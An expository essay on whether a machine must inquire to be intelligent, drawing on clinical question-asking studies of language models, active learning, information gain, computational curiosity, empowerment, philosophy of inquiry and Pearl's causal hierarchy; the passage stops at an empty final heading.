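# Whether a trained machine must ask questions to be intelligent

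## What it means for a machine to ask

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. It learns to do this by predicting text in an enormous body of writing, nearly all of which people chose for it. Some researchers hold that a system trained this way lacks something intelligence requires because it does not inquire, meaning that it does not act to get information it lacks, whether by asking a question, searching or running an experiment. Others judge intelligence by what a system can do, however it learned to do it.

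*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on medical exam questions with most of each patient's record hidden. One patient is a woman of 40 who has trouble falling asleep, little appetite and no energy. The model must pick the best treatment from a sedative, a sleeping pill and two antidepressants. A sleeping pill looks reasonable on those facts, but the hidden part of her record shows that she has grown irritable and hopeless, concentrates poorly, has lost 8.8 pounds and drinks a glass of wine instead of eating. A doctor would learn most of this from one question about her mood. The models had been trained on a great deal of psychiatry, yet they never asked for more information unless their instructions offered the option. When the instructions offered it in the simplest way, accuracy was 11.3% lower than when the same models answered from the same few facts without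 asking.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) took 181 cases that a model had diagnosed correctly with the whole file in view, hid the file, and let the model request facts. After three requests, it diagnosed 33.1% of cases correctly. When it instead picked three facts with the full file open and then diagnosed from those alone, it got 73.5% right. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because nobody who asks a question knows beforehand which answers the file contains. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and its main text and appendix name different models as the source of the main figures. In a further test on 33 cases, Ling added a single missed fact to a failed diagnosis. Adding the fact the model had ranked highest in hindsight corrected the diagnosis more often than adding another fact from the same case, by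 38.8 percentage points. The model had the medical knowledge but had not requested the fact it needed to use it.

People do not reliably volunteer the facts a machine needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) read 30 conversations between members of the public and chatbots for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In 16 of them, the opening message left out something the diagnosis needed. Doctors interview patients because a patient may not know which symptoms matter.

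People who think inquiry is part of intelligence will conclude from these results that the system has read widely but lacks something essential to a doctor's intelligence, while others will see an ordinary skill gap of the kind that more training closes. We need a clearer definition of "asking" to judge between these views, because people use the word for at least four different activities.

### Four kinds of asking

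The doctor's question about mood is a question in words, put to someone who can reply.

A request for a label is much narrower. Suppose a program has 10,000 photographs of skin and a dermatologist has time to name the condition in 300 of them. The program estimates how unsure it is about each photograph, sends her the doubtful ones, learns from her answers and estimates again. Computer scientists call this active learning: the learner chooses at least some of the data it receives next. They call whatever answers its requests the oracle, which can be a person, another program or the world itself. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017), in *Question Asking as Program Generation*, point out that most work in the field concerns simple requests like this, whereas a child will ask whether all dogs have long tails. That question is about a whole category, so a program that can only request labels for single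 pictures cannot ask it directly.

In an experiment, the learner does something to the world and watches the result. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that investigate a new material. One generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and keeps a list of the failures. The other chooses its experiments for what it would learn from them. It holds several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every experiment it could run, runs the one from whose outcome it would learn the most, and revises its hypotheses.

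Finally, a system can set itself a problem. Amayuelas and colleagues divide research into answering given questions and coming up with good ones, and observe that developers have worked mostly on answering. Their co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier attempted to automate the asking with PowerPlay, an agent that generates its own tasks as it goes.

The claim that a machine must ask questions to be intelligent means different things for different kinds of asking. If it concerns questions in words, it excludes every animal except humans, which most people who make the claim do not intend. If it concerns labels, asking only saves the dermatologist time, since the program would still learn if she labeled more photographs drawn at random. If it concerns problems a system sets itself, a machine that solved every problem it was given would still fall short until it found one of its own. Even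 Amayuelas and colleagues do not require that much for curiosity. By their criteria, an agent that designs experiments within an assigned field can count as curious, and they treat choosing the field as a further step.

For experiments, the claim concerns what a learner can find out at all. A barometer shows why. When the needle drops, a storm is likely, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not change the weather, because air pressure moves both the needle and the weather, while the finger moves only the needle. Statisticians call seeing the needle observation and pushing it intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and watching what follows. Their notation separates the two. The chance of a storm given that someone sees a low needle, P(storm | needle low), is high. The chance of a storm given that someone forces the needle low, P(storm | do(needle low)), is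 the same as it would have been without the push.

A logbook that lists only barometer readings and storms, even for a thousand years, is consistent with low readings causing storms and with something unrecorded causing both. Someone could rule out the first explanation by pushing the needle down once and seeing that no storm follows. The learner could discover the same fact by reading a trustworthy account of another person doing this. So "experiment is necessary" can mean that somebody has to intervene or that the learner has to, and arguments for one claim do not carry over to the other.

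A question in words usually yields an observation. For example, asking a woman who cannot sleep how she has been feeling gets a report from her but changes nothing about her. Altering her prescription to see whether she sleeps would be an intervention.

### How much a question tells

Whatever form a question takes, there is a standard way to say how informative it is. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With N equally likely possibilities the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of N: one bit for a coin toss, three bits for eight possibilities. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the expected entropy after it, where "expected" means averaged over the possible answers, each weighted by how likely it is:

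expected gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

In a guessing game with eight equally likely animals, the guesser starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, or entropy. If four of the animals are birds, "Is it a bird?" leaves four candidates either way, which is 2 bits, so the question yields 1 bit. "Is it the heron?" yields less on average. With probability 1/8 the answer is yes and no uncertainty remains. With probability 7/8 it is no, and seven animals are left, with an entropy of about 2.81 bits. The expected entropy after the question is 7/8 × 2.81, or about 2.46 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.54 bits. A player who can always halve the number of candidates finishes in three questions, while one who names animals one at a time needs 4.4 on average and sometimes seven.

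Rothe and colleagues used this measure to model the questions people asked in a version of the game Battleship, in which players try to locate three hidden ships on a grid. Some grammatical questions, such as whether the blue ship is larger than itself, score zero because they have only one possible answer. But the highest-scoring questions are often ones nobody would ask, such as one asking for the length of the red ship plus ten times the length of the blue one plus a hundred times the length of the purple one, which packs three answers into a single number. People prefer short questions, so the model had to penalize complexity as well as reward information gain.

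The same idea now guides some medical systems. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that lists candidate diagnoses and then looks for follow-up questions that would reduce the uncertainty among them.

The measure weights every bit equally, whereas the value of information, a related quantity, counts only how much a decision improves. The measure also relies on the asker's own probabilities, which may be wrong, so a model's probabilities can shift a lot without bringing it much closer to the truth. Ling had a model assign probabilities to competing diagnoses as it received facts, and compared the facts it had requested with those it had picked in hindsight. Over the first three steps, the probabilities shifted by broadly similar amounts (0.53 against 0.63 on a standard measure of change), but the probability of the correct diagnosis rose by only 0.08 with the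 requested facts, compared with 0.30 with those picked in hindsight.

### Asking during training and asking during use

A learner can ask questions during training or afterwards, when people use it. The photograph program asks during training, and each reply permanently changes the program. A chatbot that questions a patient asks during use. The reply becomes part of the model's input and affects what it writes next, but it doesn't change the weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how the model responds. Amayuelas and colleagues stress this point, describing the model as the same function from text to prediction before and after the conversation, with only its input changed. A model can still adapt within a conversation to what it has been told, which engineers call in-context learning. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether such adaptation could count as the updating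 they require of a curious system.

Either kind of asking can exist without the other. The photograph program may choose its own training examples for months and then sort pictures without asking anything once it is in use. *ALFA* (2025) trained a model to write better clinical questions and then tested it on MediQ's simulated patients. That model asked questions in use because people had trained it to, and it need not have asked any while it learned. Anyone who claims that intelligence requires asking therefore has to specify when the asking takes place.

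For language models the answer depends on how developers train them, which they do in stages.

**Pretraining** comes first and is the largest stage. Developers collect text, filter it and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the actual next token and computes a penalty from the probability the model gave it. If the passage runs "the patient's blood pressure was high" and the model gave "high" a probability of 1/4, the penalty is 2 bits; at 1/2 it would have been 1 bit. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This is passive training in the strict sense because nothing the model does, including how well it predicts, affects the content of the data.

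The next stage is **imitation of good answers**. People write or select examples of a request with a suitable reply, and the model trains on the replies in much the same way as before. There are far fewer examples in this stage, and they shape how the model responds to people. If they nearly always pair a complete question with a confident answer, the model learns to answer rather than ask. Li and colleagues believe the root cause of the trouble with patients is that developers train models to answer any question, even when the context is incomplete. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) found that 32 models requested too few test results in cancer cases. They suggest that training mostly on complete cases may contribute to this habit, but they did not test this.

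**Reinforcement learning** changes where the data come from. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores them. The training program then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, the adjusted model produces new answers, and the cycle repeats. Training data that the current version of the model has produced are called on-policy data, and here, for the first time, what the model learns from depends on what it does. (The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Developers sometimes let a model write many answers in the imitation stage and keep the best as examples, which brings its own output in earlier.)

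This kind of dependence falls short of inquiry. Developers usually choose the prompts and the scoring rule. The model's attempts vary largely because of random sampling, and the model does not select them for what their scores would reveal. The title *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* makes this distinction. Yet reinforcement learning can reward asking as readily as answering. Ling mentions Doctor-R1, a system that learned its strategy for questioning patients this way. So "language models learn passively" is accurate for pretraining and most imitation, but too simple for models also trained with reinforcement learning.

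### Requirement or symptom

People who connect asking with intelligence may be making any of three claims. The first is that asking is necessary for intelligence, which a single intelligent system that never asks would refute. The second is that asking is sufficient, so anything that asks is intelligent. This is hard to believe of questions in words, since a clinic's printed form asks every patient about allergies. The third and weakest claim is that asking is a marker, an observable trait that raises or lowers the probability that a system is intelligent without being part of its intelligence. Fever is a marker of infection, although some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. Testing this third claim requires comparing how often intelligent and unintelligent systems ask, because no single case can refute it.

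Even if a task requires asking, it doesn't follow that intelligence does. The woman's case as MediQ presents it is an underspecified task, which means nobody can determine the correct answer from the information given, though a lucky or well-informed guess may still be right. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave a model multiple-choice medical cases with most of the patient information removed and didn't let it ask questions. It answered 58% to 69% of them correctly, depending on the set, compared with 86% to 91% when it had all the information. Asking was therefore very useful for these cases, but the model didn't need it to get more than half of them right.

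Whether a silent system could be a counterexample depends on what intelligence is, and two definitions dominate the discussion in AI. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter looked for what a long list of definitions from psychology had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version covers every environment that a computer program could generate and whose total reward is finite. In each one, the agent acts, perceives the consequences and collects reward. Its intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards, with each environment weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Nobody can compute that sum, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence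 Measure* (2011) treats the definition as theoretical and unable to evaluate real agents directly.

Legg and Hutter consider whether a library is intelligent because it holds so much knowledge, and answer that knowledge is not enough unless something can use it for a purpose. They also decline to list the capacities an intelligent agent must have, since they take intelligence to be the effect of such capacities, whichever they are. Asking therefore has no special place in their definition. It helps in environments where the reward depends on something hidden. An agent that never looks for hidden things will get less reward in those environments, though it may do well in all the others.

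Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from the old. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building the solution in or by supplying unlimited training data. A model trained on the medical library that passes the medical exam has shown skill. To judge its intelligence, one would have to know how little it needs to master something the library does not cover. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion comes down to it.

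Asking has a more obvious role in Chollet's definition, since a learner that picks informative examples may need fewer of them. But the definition doesn't require the learner to pick them, and a good teacher who picked the same examples would reduce the experience the learner needs by just as much. Both definitions also treat intelligence as a matter of degree, so a system that never asks could be quite intelligent and still be less intelligent than it would be if it asked.

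## The case that inquiry is part of intelligence

Most people who count inquiry as part of intelligence mean experiments rather than questions in words, or more loosely any learning that comes from acting on the world and seeing what happens. Amayuelas and colleagues give the most exact account of what this kind of learner needs. They define curiosity rather than intelligence, so drawing a conclusion about intelligence from their account requires a further premise connecting the two.

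### Exploring with a fixed function

Amayuelas and colleagues write about language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or searching the web, and then reads the results. Developers often describe these agents as exploring, and to make an agent explore more, they might raise the temperature (which makes the model's random choice of tokens more varied), have the model write many answers and keep the best, or fetch documents for it to read. A higher temperature changes how the program draws from the model's predictions, and a fetched document changes what the model reads, but the function that makes the predictions stays fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues call this interaction-level exploration. They use the term model-level adaptation for cases where observations change the part of the system that predicts the environment, and its predictions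 improve.

This argument does not require the weights to change while the agent works. On this view, the language model is one component of a larger system that also has a part that predicts the environment, a lasting memory, and a rule for choosing actions. The predicting part could be a list of hypotheses in plain English that the system revises after each result.

### Five commitments

On this account, a curious agent has to meet up to five commitments. The example of the agent that studies a new material shows how they fit together. Suppose the material is an alloy and one batch keeps cracking. The agent considers two hypotheses equally likely, that the batch is impure or that the workshop cools it too fast.

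The agent has to *predict the environment*, so each hypothesis must imply something about what the alloy will do. If the agent slowly cools a sample from the batch, the impurity hypothesis predicts a crack and the cooling hypothesis predicts none. These predictions must be about the world rather than the agent's own writing, and some methods that developers call curious don't meet this requirement. Curiosity-Driven Exploration, for example, gives a model a bonus for answers to which it assigns a low probability. This encourages variety, but the model could earn the bonus without learning anything about alloys.

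The agent must also *update from interaction*. If the slowly cooled sample holds, the agent should drop the impurity hypothesis and make better predictions about other samples. The improvement must come from that observation, so metallurgical knowledge from pretraining doesn't count, nor does looking up the answer in a fixed collection of documents. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's later predictions with those of a control agent that never saw the results.

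An agent could do all this and still pick its experiments at random. A curious agent has to *act to learn*, which means choosing experiments for what it expects to learn from them. Cooling another sample fast has an expected information gain of 0 bits because both hypotheses predict a crack, while cooling one slowly has an expected gain of 1 bit. Many agents with memories don't make this comparison. Reflexion keeps notes on its past failures and Voyager builds up a library of code that worked, but both choose their next action by the reward for the task, without estimating what they would learn from it.

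The agent must then *retain the improvement*. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, so the record of the experiment eventually drops out. The proposed test is to clear the context and check whether the agent still predicts well, then erase its long-term storage too and check whether the advantage disappears.

The remaining commitment, to *choose what to investigate*, applies only in open-ended settings where nobody supplies the problem. Automated research systems such as AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist pick their own subproblems, but only within limits that people set. Amayuelas and colleagues know of no system that meets all five commitments.

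The other four are achievable. WorldLLM keeps hypotheses in ordinary language about how an environment responds, revises them after seeing results, and chooses actions where its predictions are poor. It never changes its weights, and Amayuelas and colleagues present it as an example of all four. They based these verdicts on published designs, not on their own tests. Where a system's workings are hidden inside a trained network, they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in it.

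### Rewarding surprise and rewarding progress

The commitments come from older work on building curiosity into machines. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning agent for surprise. The agent predicts what will happen next and receives a larger reward for a larger error, which drives it toward the parts of the world it models badly. *Computational Curiosity* (2015), a survey of such systems, describes their purpose as giving a control system an intrinsic desire to improve its model of the world.

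Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors has a well-known flaw, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. If the agent is in a room with a television that shows static, it collects the most reward by watching the screen forever, because static is unpredictable and the agent's error never falls.

The repair, which Schmidhuber also published in 1991, is to reward the fall in the error instead of the error itself. This is learning progress:

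progress = error before practice − error after practice

With invented numbers, a room with three things to watch might look like this to the agent:

| What the agent watches | Error before practice | Error after practice | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television static | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A clock it already understands | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A new toy piano | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An agent that seeks prediction error will choose the static both before and after practice, while one that seeks learning progress will choose the piano, then choose it less often as it masters it. Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of compression. An agent that finds a regularity can store its history in fewer bits, and its reward is the rate at which that record shrinks. Static gives it no reward because there is no regularity to find.

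*Computational Curiosity* describes how Storck and colleagues extended this approach to environments where the same action can have different results. Their system chooses the examples that it predicts will improve it most. Each toss of a fair coin is unpredictable, but once an agent has learned that the odds are even, it can learn nothing more from the coin.

Progress is harder to measure than error, because the agent has to estimate its error twice and take the difference. Amayuelas and colleagues report that plain prediction error worked best as a reward in WorldLLM. Rewarding progress is better in principle, but that version did worse because of trouble with the estimates.

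### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems must increasingly learn from data they generate by acting. They grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently. But a system that only imitates will not find new theorems or scientific breakthroughs in the record of what people already know.

Human judgment can impose the same limit on reinforcement learning. If an expert rates cake recipes only by reading them, the system can never learn that a recipe the expert dislikes makes a good cake. It could learn this if someone baked the cake and reported how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call a reward based on the taste report grounded, because it comes from a consequence of the action. They would like agents to learn this way from streams of action and observation that last months or years.

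Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks each step. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that practice can take a system beyond its examples when a computer can check every attempt exactly. It is weaker evidence about medicine, where checking takes months and the result may be ambiguous. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents succeeded at games but did not progress from simulations to open-ended problems in the real world.

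They also argue from history. A system trained on human thought of 5,000 years ago would have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by forming hypotheses and running experiments, so a system that cannot test what it inherits will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The history shows that somebody had to experiment, but most physicists learned quantum mechanics from teachers and books, and we still consider them intelligent.

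Silver and Sutton's argument is of limited use here for two reasons. First, its conclusion is about superhuman ability, so a machine could fall short of that and still be as intelligent as a person in many respects. Second, experience is broader than inquiry. An agent that tries things for reward gets information from every attempt, whether or not it chose the attempt for that information. Silver and Sutton mention curiosity as one technique for exploration, but they do not define their learner as needing it.

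### Children as experimenters

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, comes to a similar view from studying childhood, and by experiments she means interventions. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, contrasts a young child with a language model that predicts that "fire" and "smoke" occur together without any conception that fire causes smoke. Inborn knowledge could not have covered television remotes, but the child can work out how one functions by seeking out evidence that bears on her causal question.

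Yiu and colleagues think that a learner needs to do more than seek information. They cite the noisy TV, a screen of random static, as a case where systems that seek information gain fail. But whether these systems fail depends on what kind of information they seek. Static contains a lot of information about the dots on the screen but none about how the world works, so an agent that counts only the second kind will ignore it. That agent might still memorize facts it can never use.

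Yiu and colleagues propose a different reward, empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens. It is the mutual information between actions (A) and outcomes (O):

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's action is known. If a remote has a dead battery and the screen is full of static, the outcome is highly uncertain, but knowing which button the child pressed doesn't help to predict it, so the two terms are equal and empowerment is zero. With a working remote and eight channels, a child who presses all eight buttons equally often has 3 bits of empowerment. If she presses only two of them, again equally often, she has 1 bit. Empowerment is therefore higher when an agent takes varied actions with reliable effects, which is roughly how a good experimenter behaves. A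 baby who discovers that moving a stick moves whatever it touches can later use the stick to pull in a toy.

Yiu and colleagues also tested children and adults, and found both sensitive to how controllable and how variable the effects of their actions were. That supports their account of how people learn about causes, but it cannot rule out that another kind of learner could acquire the same knowledge. The studies they cite for the weakness of language models at causal reasoning date from 2021 to 2024. They also discuss how people know that the moon causes the tides, though nobody can move the moon to see what the tides do. For Yiu and colleagues, the causal claim means that the tides would change if someone could move the moon. This is a claim about what causation is, and it doesn't require anyone to have intervened before people can know the cause.

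Gopnik concludes from the difference between children and language models that the models' lack of direct contact with the world sharply limits their capacity to innovate usefully, according to *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, a Programmable Mutter post by her co-author Henry Farrell. In her view, people should therefore compare the models with writing, print and libraries rather than with intelligent agents. This comparison fits a model that has only read, but it fits less well once the model can run code, see it fail and try something else.

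### Having a question in mind

Philosophers of inquiry start with the state of mind of the person asking. Friedman (2020), in *Zetetic Epistemology*, describes someone who walks past some boats, wonders what the "S.S." in their names stands for, and walks on. A week later she wins a boat, has to name it, and looks the answer up. The question was already open for her when she first wondered about it, though she had not begun to investigate. On Friedman's account, a question is open for a person when she has an "interrogative attitude" toward it, such as curiosity or wondering. These attitudes are directed at the question and involve, loosely speaking, wanting to know the answer. Merely understanding a question is different, since a person can understand it while knowing the answer or not caring about it.

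This condition differs from all four kinds of asking. The woman by the water asked nobody anything, while a clinic's form contains questions but does not wonder about them. A chatbot's question to a patient is weak evidence either way, because the same words could come from a trained habit or from something that functions like wanting to know. Amayuelas and colleagues' test for acting to learn would help distinguish the two. It offers an agent two actions that serve its task about equally well and checks whether the agent prefers the more informative one. Even then, the preference might come from a reward that programmers chose, so it would remain unclear whether the question was the agent's or theirs.

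Friedman writes about epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and makes no claim about what intelligence requires. She argues that epistemology has concentrated on what to believe once evidence has arrived and should also cover how to seek it. People learn some things by accident, as when thunder booms, and others on purpose, as when someone goes downstairs and knocks on a colleague's door to find out whether she is at work. Friedman remarks that people are not "mere informational filter-feeders". A defender of the view that intelligence requires inquiry could build on that, since a creature that learned only from information that happened to reach it would lack a large part of what people do with their minds. Friedman also cites Peter Carruthers, who argues that questioning attitudes are among the foundations of human and animal minds, and if he is right, creatures that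 cannot speak can still inquire.

Friedman nevertheless resists a sharp division between observation and experiment. She quotes the nineteenth-century astronomer John Herschel, who compared observation to listening to a story and experiment to cross-examining a witness, but held that the two differ in degree rather than in kind. If he is right, it is hard to see how intelligence could begin exactly where observation ends and experiment starts.

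### The argument in premises

None of these authors writes out a complete argument from inquiry to intelligence. Assembled from their work, it might run as follows:

1. An intelligent system can deal with situations that neither its designers nor its training data anticipated.
2. Some of those situations call for information that the system does not have and cannot work out.
3. Often nobody will supply that information unless the system acts to get it.
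4. A system that chooses actions for what they would reveal gets such information far more reliably than one that depends on luck.
5. So an intelligent system must inquire.

The claim about unanticipated situations fits both Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and Chollet's. Someone who thinks broad, fixed competence is already intelligence would reject the claim, and the argument gives them no reason to accept it.

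Some situations call for information that a system lacks, as when a patient's history is hidden. This is less obvious in mathematics, where the validity of a proof follows from the rules, so a powerful enough reasoner could work it out without trying anything. AlphaProof's millions of attempts made up for reasoning it could not do in one go, rather than supplying new facts about the world. The premise therefore holds for facts about the world and for systems with limited computing power.

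The premise that nobody will supply the information is the weakest. Parents, teachers and books supply a great deal without being asked, and books include the results of experiments that the reader could never run. A developer can train a system on records of what other experimenters did and saw. The premise is stronger for a system already in use, because people often leave out information it needs, as patients do with chatbots.

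The chance of succeeding by luck depends on the problem. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, argues that curiosity lets organisms solve complex problems in which rewards are rare or deceptive, meaning that following them leads away from the solution. For example, a lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations, so a learner rewarded only when the lock opens will need about 5,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a learner that listens for clicks can settle one dial at a time and needs no more than 40. The clicks themselves bring no reward, so only a learner that values information has a reason to seek them. Where rewards are frequent and lead toward the solution, a learner that ignores such clues may do nearly as well.

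Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. The premises are qualified by "some", "often" and "more reliably", so they show only that a system that inquires will cope with more situations than an otherwise equal system that doesn't. To conclude that an intelligent system must inquire, one would have to show that every kind of intelligence involves situations where the information is missing, nobody offers it and luck isn't enough. Oudeyer's claim doesn't establish this, but it does connect curiosity to intelligence by giving a reason to expect that curious systems will achieve more.

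### Whether the definition decides the matter

A critic could say that Amayuelas and colleagues settle the question by definition. They list requirements for curiosity, observe that most language-model agents fail them, and conclude that the agents are not curious. They are open about this, asking the field to reserve the word for systems that meet the requirements and saying that doing so has little downside.

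We can test the complaint by removing the word "intelligence" from the claim. The claim is then that most current language-model agents do not choose actions for what they would learn and then retain what they learn. This could be false of a particular agent, so the definition has not settled it in advance. The complaint does succeed against anyone who includes curiosity in the definition of intelligence and then presents language models' lack of it as a discovery. That person needs a reason for the definition. The argument from rare rewards is one, but it supports curiosity only as a means to success, not as part of intelligence.

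### Whether in-context learning is enough

The other objection is that language models already do the required updating. As an agent's context fills with results, its predictions improve because of what it has observed. Amayuelas and colleagues cite work that interprets in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, meaning the model behaves as if it were weighing hypotheses and shifting toward those that fit the text so far. They concede that such a model can meet the commitments to predict the environment and to update from interaction. They call in-context learning a boundary case and reply that it falls short on the other two commitments that apply to an assigned task, because nothing in it makes the agent choose actions for what it would learn from them, and the improvement is lost when the text leaves the context window.

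The reply about retention is a sound point about their definition but a weak one about intelligence. A person with severe amnesia may follow an argument, ask sensible questions and solve a new puzzle, then remember none of it an hour later. Most people would call her impaired but still intelligent. She could also keep a notebook, and so can an agent. Silver and Sutton, who emphasize learning from experience, do not require the weights to change either. They count adaptation within the context as one way a system can learn by trial and error.

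Ordinary reinforcement learning also fails to meet Amayuelas and colleagues' definition of curiosity, even though it changes the model's weights. Those changes happen between episodes of training, but curiosity as they define it has to guide what the agent does next based on what it has just seen. By that standard, a model with fixed weights that revises its hypotheses during a task comes closer to being curious than one that changes only when its developers retrain it.

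The reply is strongest on the last point, acting to learn. A model may take in everything it reads and still do nothing to get more. Amayuelas and colleagues cite recent work by Engländer and colleagues, who found that agents discover useful information in their environment and then fail to act on it. They also describe how Elmoznino and colleagues tried to add the ability to seek information. That team kept a model's weights fixed and trained a separate policy, a rule for choosing actions, to pick the actions that would most improve the model's in-context predictions. The method worked only when the actions did not change the environment, but many experiments do change it, as when a test permanently cracks an alloy sample.

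## The case that passive training can be enough

Researchers who judge a system by what it can do may agree that inquiry matters and still think passive training is enough. On this view, a system might learn to inquire from a record of other people's inquiries, much as a student might learn from a book on experimental method.

### Judging by performance

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, since he thought it absurd to answer the question by polling people on what the words mean. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman he cannot see and tries to tell which is which, for example by asking about the length of their hair. The man tries to fool him, while the woman tries to help him. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether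 the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

The outcome of Turing's imitation game doesn't depend on how the machine learned to answer. The machine doesn't have to ask anything either, since the interrogator asks the questions. An interrogator could still test whether the machine asks questions when it needs to, by describing a woman who cannot sleep and asking how to treat her. A machine that named a pill without asking about her mood might reveal what it is, but one that had learned everything from a fixed library would pass this part of the test if it asked.

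Chollet warns that a machine may show skill only because its training data contained the answer. A fair test of whether passive training can teach inquiry must therefore involve something that was not in the data.

### Pearl's objection

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the do(...) notation, argued that a passive learner must fail any such test about cause and effect. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts questions into three levels. Association covers what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as a disease from a symptom. Intervention covers what will happen if we do something, such as whether an aspirin will cure a headache. Counterfactuals cover what would have happened if we had acted differently, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Answering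 a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

An invented hospital record shows why. It covers 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill:

| Patients | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

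Patients who took the drug recovered less often, 58% against 70%. But suppose the doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients, and nothing besides severity affected both their choice and the recovery. Then the right method is to take the recovery rate at each level of severity (z) and weight it by how common that level is among all patients:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, z) × P(z)

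This gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% with the drug, and 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55% without it, so the drug helps. Suppose instead that the hospital gave the drug to patients at random and recorded severity afterwards, and that the drug made many illnesses severe. Then the raw comparison is correct and the drug does harm. The table is consistent with both stories, and adding a million patients would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which story is true.

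Pearl claims that nobody can infer the effects of interventions from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data". Better training methods don't help, because a system that optimizes only properties of the observed data stays at the level of association. In the 2018 Quanta Magazine interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he applied this to deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models, and called its achievements curve fitting.

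He is right about the table, but his argument doesn't show that an observer can never learn what an intervention would do. An observer who knew how the doctors had chosen their patients could work out the drug's effect without giving it to anybody, though that knowledge would have to come from somewhere other than the table.

### Experiments in print

The text that language models learn from often contains the missing knowledge. A doctor may write that the hospital reserved the drug for its sickest patients, which tells the reader how to interpret the table. Or she may write that she assigned the drug by tossing a coin, in which case she is reporting an intervention. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the data in a scientific paper do not become observational just because we read the paper instead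 of writing it. A model may therefore learn from many experiments even though its training is passive.

Pearl has accepted much of this. When his co-author Dana Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked for his reaction to ChatGPT, he said it had made him reconsider his proof, because he had not allowed for training text that contains causal information. In another interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he said that language models do not break the rule about levels, because they read data that doctors and other authors have already interpreted.

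*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the older version of the objection. It describes any system that learns only from observational data as "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", and counts virtually all current large language models among such systems. The proof applies to a learner that has only the hospital table, so it does not cover one that has also read the doctors' notes.

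Pearl now has a narrower complaint, that models may repeat causal knowledge without being able to extend it. He told Mackenzie about a puzzle in which two soldiers fire at a prisoner on a captain's signal, and either shot would kill him. ChatGPT needed several prompts before it gave an excellent answer to whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had held his fire. Pearl expected that anyone who gave it a problem about inoculations with the same structure would have to start over. Willig and colleagues, whom Lampinen and colleagues cite, similarly argue that language models recite the causal knowledge in their data and that we should not expect them to generalize from it.

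*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) grants that newer systems have improved on questions about interventions when the questions resemble their training data, but finds no such improvement on counterfactuals. It attributes this limitation to the systems' architecture. Pearl's proof can't support that claim, because it concerns the information in the data and would apply equally to a person who had seen only the same data.

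### Learning to experiment by imitation

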